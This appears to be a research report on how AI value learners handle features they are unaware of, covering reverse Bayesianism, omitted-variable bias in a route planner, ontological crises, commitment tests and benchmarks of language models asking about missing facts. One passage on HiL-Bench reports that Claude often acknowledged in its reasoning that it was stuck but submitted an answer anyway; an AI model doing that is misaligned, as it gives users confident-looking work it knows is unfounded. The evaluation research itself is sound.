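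Awareness Reflection permits violations of reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson imagine somebody who gives "sunny" and "cloudy" probabilities of 0.4 each, and 0.2 to some other weather she can't specify. She expects that once she can specify it, her probabilities for sunny and cloudy will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chances. The averages are 0.4 each, as Awareness Reflection requires, but she is certain that the ratio will no longer be 1 to 1.

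The second principle, Preference Awareness Reflection, concerns choices. If an agent predicts that it will rank two options differently once it is more aware, and nothing else will change, it should not rank them the way it does now. The prediction is an average over possible later values. Suppose the planner thinks a discovery has a one-third chance of leaving A ahead by 7 points and a two-thirds chance of leaving B ahead by 5. On average B will be ahead by 1, so the planner should recommend B now, before anyone has named the feature.

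Both principles assume that the agent can assign probabilities to its own later opinions. A designer could estimate these probabilities from past corrections. But the principles only constrain what the agent believes and prefers before the discovery, and don't determine which revision it should make afterward.

### Why learned weights have to change

Learned reward weights are a hard case for keeping old ratios, because a learner that lacks a feature includes some of that feature's effect in the weights of the features it has. The following example illustrates this with numbers invented for this report, and it does not involve fuel.

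Suppose the user's true weights are −1 on minutes and −4 on noise, and that on the roads she has driven, every extra minute comes with 0.2 units less noise. A planner without a noise variable then learns

weight on minutes = −1 + (−4) · (−0.2) = −0.2

Each extra minute lowers her score for a route by 1 point, but the quiet that comes with it adds 0.8. Because the planner leaves out quiet, it estimates that a minute lowers the score by only 0.2 points, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. It still predicts her choices well as long as each extra minute brings the same amount of quiet. When a longer road is just as loud as a shorter one, the planner underestimates how much she minds each extra minute by a factor of five.

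Suppose the planner starts with only two hypotheses about the weight on minutes, −0.2 and −1, and considers them equally likely. It sees ten choices between a short road and one that is 5 minutes longer and 1 unit quieter. The short road is 1 point better by her true weights, and she takes it seven times. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the odds are now about 7,600 to 1 in favour of −0.2.

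The designer then adds noise to the formula and treats weights of 0 and −4 on it as equally likely, whatever the weight on minutes. If the planner applies reverse Bayesianism to its current beliefs, it keeps the odds of 7,600 to 1, and nearly half of its probability goes to the pair with −0.2 on minutes and −4 on noise. That pair predicts that she takes the longer road 19 times in 20, but she has just taken the shorter one seven times in ten. If she then chooses the quieter of two equally long roads five times in a row, the planner becomes confident in this pair. It would send her on a ten-minute detour to avoid 1 unit of noise, calculating that she gains 2 points when she actually loses 6.

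A defender of the rule can answer that the planner applied it at the wrong point. It should have gone back to the prior it held before any data, extended that to include noise, and then reconsidered all the old choices. Minutes weights of −0.2 and −1 were equally probable in the original prior, and they stay equally probable in the extended one, where each of the four pairs gets 25 per cent. Updating on the ten choices then gives:

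| Weight on minutes | Weight on noise | Short road's lead | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | Just under 50% |
| −1 | −4 | 1 | Just under 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 5 | Under 0.01% |
| −0.2 | −4 | −3 | Under 0.01% |

The odds between −0.2 and −1 were 7,600 to 1 and are now almost exactly even, and the absurd pair is gone. Adding road noise to the model hasn't yet restored the true weight, because noise and minutes always changed together in the old data, so the two leading pairs fit it equally well. Choices in which noise and minutes vary separately can distinguish the two pairs. If she picks the quieter of two equally long roads five times, the probability of the true pair rises to about 97 per cent.

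The defence therefore works here, provided that the planner has kept its old data and somebody can find out how loud those roads were. The designer also has to choose a prior for the weight on noise after seeing choices that noise might explain, which risks overfitting.

The same procedure works for the surprise party. Suppose you originally thought friendship 20 times as likely as an affair. What you saw had a probability of 0.2 given an affair and 0.001 given friendship, so an affair then seemed 10 times as likely as friendship. Once you allow for parties, what you saw has a probability of, say, 0.02 given friendship, and friendship is twice as likely as an affair. Your prior ratio of 20 to 1 hasn't changed. Steele and Stefánsson reject a two-stage account in which awareness grows first and beliefs then shift again, because the second stage looks like learning with nothing to prompt it.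 That objection is weaker when the second stage consists of reconsidering particular evidence.

Reconsidering old data doesn't help with Mahtani's pair. The question there is how to extend the prior, which has to be answered before old data can be reconsidered.

Learned weights raise a version of that question. "The weight on minutes is −0.2" could mean that an extra minute lowers her score by 0.2 points on roads like those she has driven, including the effect of any change in noise that comes with it. It could also mean that an extra minute lowers her score by 0.2 points when noise stays the same. The old data strongly support the first claim, which remains true after the discovery, but provide little evidence for the second. Steele and Stefánsson think it ad hoc to rescue reverse Bayesianism by claiming that a discovery changes which proposition a sentence expresses. But the meaning of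 a regression weight does depend on what else is in the formula. A designer who carries an old weight over unchanged treats evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

### When the old terms disappear

So far the planner has kept its old variables, but some discoveries replace them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to the states of its model, and which then adopts a better model without those states. The agent's goal is then no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model is about.

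For models with finitely many states, de Blanc proposes to carry the utility function over in three steps:

1. Look for translations between the old states and the new ones. A translation may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with some probability and to another with the rest.
2. Choose the translations that make the two models' predictions agree best. Translating a state and then predicting what an action does should give nearly the same result as predicting first and then translating. De Blanc measures the disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.
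3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates to.

In his example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations, worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 from left to right, and then learns that there are five. In both models, an agent that tries to move past either end stays where it is, so the new ends correspond to the old ones and keep their values of 0 and 30. The middle of the five locations has no exact counterpart in the old model. If it translates to the old second and third locations with equal probability, it is worth 15.

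The method doesn't require anyone to explain what the old goal was for, which is also its main weakness. It matches states by how they behave, so if two rooms in the old model behaved identically and only one was valuable, a translation that swapped them would fit just as well. The method also can't account for something new that matters, because every new value is an average of old ones. For example, a quiet trip and a loud one that take the same minutes and fuel would both translate to the planner's old entry for such a trip, so both would be worth −26.

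Now suppose the user buys an electric car. Her planner's formula has a weight of −2 on fuel, which the new car doesn't use. Routes A and B used 3 and 4 units of fuel and now use 6 and 8 kilowatt-hours of charge. If the planner matches the battery's behaviour to the tank's, 2 kilowatt-hours are equivalent to 1 unit of fuel, so each kilowatt-hour gets a weight of −1. That may be roughly right if she minded the expense of fuel, but if she minded the fumes, the planner should drop the term.

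De Blanc argues that an agent has to resolve such a crisis before it can plan, but the planner may not have to. With noise in the formula, B leads A by 7 − 2*k* points, where *k* is the number of points she would deduct per kilowatt-hour. The planner can recommend B for any *k* below 3.5 and ask her later why she minded fuel.

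## Testing whether a learner allows for missing features

A tester who can't look inside a planner learns little from a single recommendation. A planner that gives noise too little weight and one that has no variable for noise would both recommend route A, whether or not they suspect that something is missing. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, proves a similar result for missing options. If a person's preferences among the options in front of her are consistent, a tester can't tell from them whether she knows of every option. Asking her about the others would spoil the test by making her aware of them.

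### Refusing every plan

Piermont looks instead at how people commit to future choices. In his example, Hal needs a new phone in six months and has to tell his mother today which one to buy. If he is only unsure about prices, he can cover every case with what Piermont calls a contingent plan, such as "buy *x* if it costs less than *y*, and otherwise buy *y*". If Hal suspects that a phone he has never heard of might be better, he can't write a plan that covers it, so he would rather wait.

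A plan is acceptable to somebody if she knows now that the option it picks will be available when the time comes, and that she won't then know of a better one. For a finite number of possible states, Piermont proves two results:

- Somebody who is aware of every option in every state finds at least one plan acceptable, however uncertain she is.
- Somebody who finds every plan unacceptable knows that there may be an option she is unaware of.

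So if someone would pay to delay a choice even though she could commit to any plan she liked, uncertainty over contingencies she can describe can't explain it. A general taste for keeping options open is much weaker evidence of unawareness, because Piermont shows that a fully aware person who expects to learn more about her own tastes would have it too.

To measure the reluctance, the tester asks the person for her best plan and the payment she would need to commit to it, then draws a random amount. If the amount is at least her price, she receives it and the plan binds her. Otherwise she waits. She gains nothing by misstating her price, and a fully aware person would name zero. The tester doesn't have to mention anything the person hasn't thought of, or even know what is missing. Karni and Vierø also infer anticipated discoveries from choices, but Piermont points out that their analyst must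 already know what the person is aware of.

The test detects awareness of unawareness, not unawareness itself. A person may refuse every plan because she can't rule out a missing option, even though nothing is missing. If she doesn't suspect that anything is missing, she will accept a plan. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) says a person shows plain unawareness of an event when she treats both the event and its negation as null, meaning that what she would get in either case doesn't affect her choices. But describing the event to her in order to test this makes her aware of it.

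Piermont's theorems are about missing options, whereas the route planner knows both routes and lacks a feature. In his formal language, a plan can depend on what somebody will later know about her own preferences. The planner could therefore write "take B if I know by then that B is better, and otherwise take A", and this plan is acceptable even if the planner suspects a missing feature. The tester could adapt the test by accepting only plans that refer to features the planner has named. A planner that is unsure whether the weight on noise is 0 or 4 can write "take B if the weight is 4, and otherwise take A", so waiting is worth nothing to it. Suppose another planner sees a 30 per cent chance of learning about a drawback it can't name, which would put B ahead by 5 points. It can't write a plan that refers to that drawback, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to it.

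A learner may refuse to commit for reasons other than unawareness. Piermont notes that people may refuse because they doubt that a court could enforce a plan that depends on what they privately know. A program might refuse because a complete plan would be too long to write, or because its training rewarded it for deferring to people. The tester can check for such causes by repeating the offer in a toy world after giving the program all of that world's rules. If the program still chooses to wait, unawareness isn't the reason.

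### Experiments with people

Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tested whether people take risks differently after an unforeseen outcome. Their 437 participants each made 48 choices between a lottery and a sure payment of $9.00 to $16.50, in three phases of 16. Phases 1 and 3 used the same fully described lottery. In phase 2, a different lottery paid $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25, and five groups received different information about it:

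| Group | People | What they saw at the start of phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 108 | All five outcomes and their relative likelihoods |
| Unaware | 82 | Only $14, $20 and $25, with no hint of any others |
| Aware, number known | 81 | The same three and two question marks |
| Aware, number unknown | 86 | The same three and a sign that others were hidden |
| Ambiguity | 80 | All five outcomes, but no likelihoods for $0 and $8 |

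The screen showed relative likelihoods (e.g. a payment of $14 was 12 times as likely as one of $25), because probabilities that didn't add up to one would have revealed that some amounts were hidden. If somebody chose the lottery and it paid a hidden amount, the screen displayed a message announcing a surprise.

Ma and Schipper estimated the sure payment that each person considered as good as the phase 3 lottery. These estimates didn't differ significantly between the groups, and each group's estimated difference from the control group was at most about the size of its standard error. The changes between phases 1 and 3 didn't differ significantly either, except that among the 138 people whose choices were consistent in both phases, the ambiguity group differed from the control group. People in the ambiguity group had known every outcome, so this difference isn't an effect of unawareness.

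Ma and Schipper expected to find an effect, and they call their result preliminary. They tested only one lottery, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The surprises were also mild, since no outcome was a loss. They cite field studies that report greater risk aversion after war or a financial crisis.

In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion*, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2016) found that people who had faced hidden information seemed more risk-averse afterwards. Ma and Schipper suggest that, because the lotteries went from seven outcomes to two, participants may instead have suspected that some outcomes were still hidden. That suspicion would be a flaw in a study of risk preferences, but it is what a test of value learners is meant to detect. Both explanations predict that people take the sure payment more often, so that choice alone can't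 distinguish them. Similarly, a planner that keeps to a familiar road could be either averse to risk or allowing for missing features.

These experiments hid outcomes. *The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2022) comes closer to studying missing features. In its games, two players try to choose the same visual object, and the experimenters vary which attributes of the objects the players are aware of.

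### Holding out a feature

A tester can delete a feature from a program and run the same system again. Suppose a simulated user has the true weights from the running example, and the tester deletes the planner's noise variable and everything computed from it.

The deleted feature has to matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this by the regret of not knowing a fact, which is the loss that even the safest plan might incur:

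regret = min_plan max( loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true )

Suppose the fact in question is whether the user minds noise. Choosing A loses 5 points if they do and 0 if they don't, while choosing B loses 0 points if they do and 7 if they don't. A is the safer choice because its largest possible loss is smaller, so the regret is 5 points. Tang and colleagues divide each loss by the value of the best plan. If both roads were equally loud, A would be best either way and the regret would be zero.

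The tester then measures four things:

- **Noticing:** does the planner mark the user's choices as unexplained, for example through a low β?
- **Asking:** does it ask a question that could reveal the gap?
- **Recovery:** does it then rank roads correctly that she has never driven? The feature-teaching experiments tested recovery but not noticing, because the researchers told people what to teach.
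- **Stopping:** does it go back to asking as rarely as it does when nothing is missing?

A learner can notice that something is missing without asking about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and carries on, or shows no sign of noticing a gap.

The same planner also needs control runs. In one, it keeps its noise variable, so nothing is missing. In another, noise is missing but every road is equally loud. In a third, nothing is missing but the user chooses carelessly, which lowers β for a reason that has nothing to do with features. Suppose each question costs the user 2 points, a wrong route costs her 5, and an answer is enough to get that day's route right. Over ten trips, the total losses are:

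| Planner | Noise missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 50 | 0 |
| Asks before every trip | 20 | 20 |
| Asks once, after she objects to two trips | 12 | 0 |

Without controls, the planner that always asks looks much better than the one that never asks. If three runs out of four are controls, with nothing missing, the order reverses, and the planner that always asks has an average loss of 20 while the one that never asks has 12.5. The tester should therefore report the two columns separately.

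A discovery can be a good reason to expect more discoveries. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program but deliberately doesn't tell him about the best programming language for the job. She fears that hearing of it would make him realise how much else he doesn't know, and turn the job down. Similarly, a planner that has just learned about noise may be right to ask more questions for a while. The tester should check that it asks fewer and fewer questions over later trips without surprises.

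### Language models and incomplete requests

Tests of language models usually remove a fact from a request. Tang and colleagues use 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vans or staff. A simulated operator knows the missing facts and answers questions about specific objects. Only the first plan counts towards the main score, because rejecting it would reveal that something was missing. A loss of 0 means the plan is optimal, and a loss of 1 means it can't be carried out or costs at least twice as much as the best plan.

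| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't be carried out | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Most of the loss came from not finding out the facts. To see whether the models asked about the right things, Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar ones that don't. In one task, the best plan depends on vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline but not on vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the important facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the matching unimportant ones. On most of the large tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions on each of those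 tasks but learned only 37 per cent of the important facts. The results come from a single run per task, and the work is still in progress.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. After a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. A held-out-feature test would make recovery look too easy if its simulated user were more helpful than real people.

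In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested slightly older models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. Given three attempts and all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved 39.3 per cent, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0 to 17.3 per cent. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10 per cent when it had to ask.

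Their score for asking combines precision, the share of questions that address a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A model that finds four out of five gaps but asks 50 questions has 80 per cent recall, 8 per cent precision and a score of 14.5 per cent. Noticing a gap didn't always stop a model from answering. In 45 per cent of what Trinh and colleagues class as alignment failures by Claude, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

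Models differ widely in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested each model in 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A high rate isn't necessarily better, since models in *LHAW* (2026) that asked selectively tended to gain more from each question. The software around a model may also matter, so *AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same tasks with full and reduced information on different combinations of model and software.

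*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) can show whether a model stops asking when nothing is missing, because its agents can ask questions on the complete task as well as on one with a rule removed. Some agents put an object in the wrong box without ever asking for the missing sorting rule. Precision and harmless twins don't show whether a model stops asking, and Tang and colleagues' runs with all the facts are a weaker control because they have no operator to ask.

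### Familiar omissions and unfamiliar ones

People often leave out what they take for granted. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements, such as privacy or accessibility needs. The best model passed 48.3 per cent. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) has 400 requests from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. A refugee without papers, for example, might ask how to treat a burn but not mention her legal status. The only clue to such circumstances may be an elaborate workaround for a simple problem, just as a driver's detour may be the only clue that she minds noise.

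A model can do well on such tests by recognising a familiar kind of omission. For example, a model whose instructions leave out noise may still ask about it just because it learned in training that noise is a common complaint. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions about databases, and it also improved on programming tasks. They conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. But both sets of tasks had the same three kinds of gap (missing, ambiguous and contradictory information), so the result shows transfer to a new subject but not to a new kind of gap.

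The scoring rules can also disadvantage a learner that allows for features it can't name. Tang and colleagues' operator doesn't answer "any other constraints?", and a question that matches no listed gap lowers a model's Ask-F1. These rules stop a model from passing with one all-purpose question. For the route planner, though, an open question may be the only way to learn about noise. A tester could allow such questions with a penalty, and have the simulated user mention only one or two things that come to mind.

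To test how the planner handles an unfamiliar omission, the tester could invent a feature. Each road would get an arbitrary number, stored in the raw data under a meaningless label, and the simulated user would avoid roads with high numbers. No list of common complaints would include this feature, so the planner could find it only by following up choices it couldn't explain. In the control runs, the data would still include the numbers, but the user would ignore them.

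The tester can still only delete or invent features she has thought of. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) warns that rewards built from criteria people can state steer a system away from preferences they haven't put into words. A test built from such criteria could miss the same preferences. A partial remedy is to freeze the planner and wait. If users start complaining about a level crossing six months later, the tester can check whether the planner had marked their choices there on the earlier trips as unexplained. This works even if nobody thought of level crossings when designing the test, but it still misses anything users never mention.
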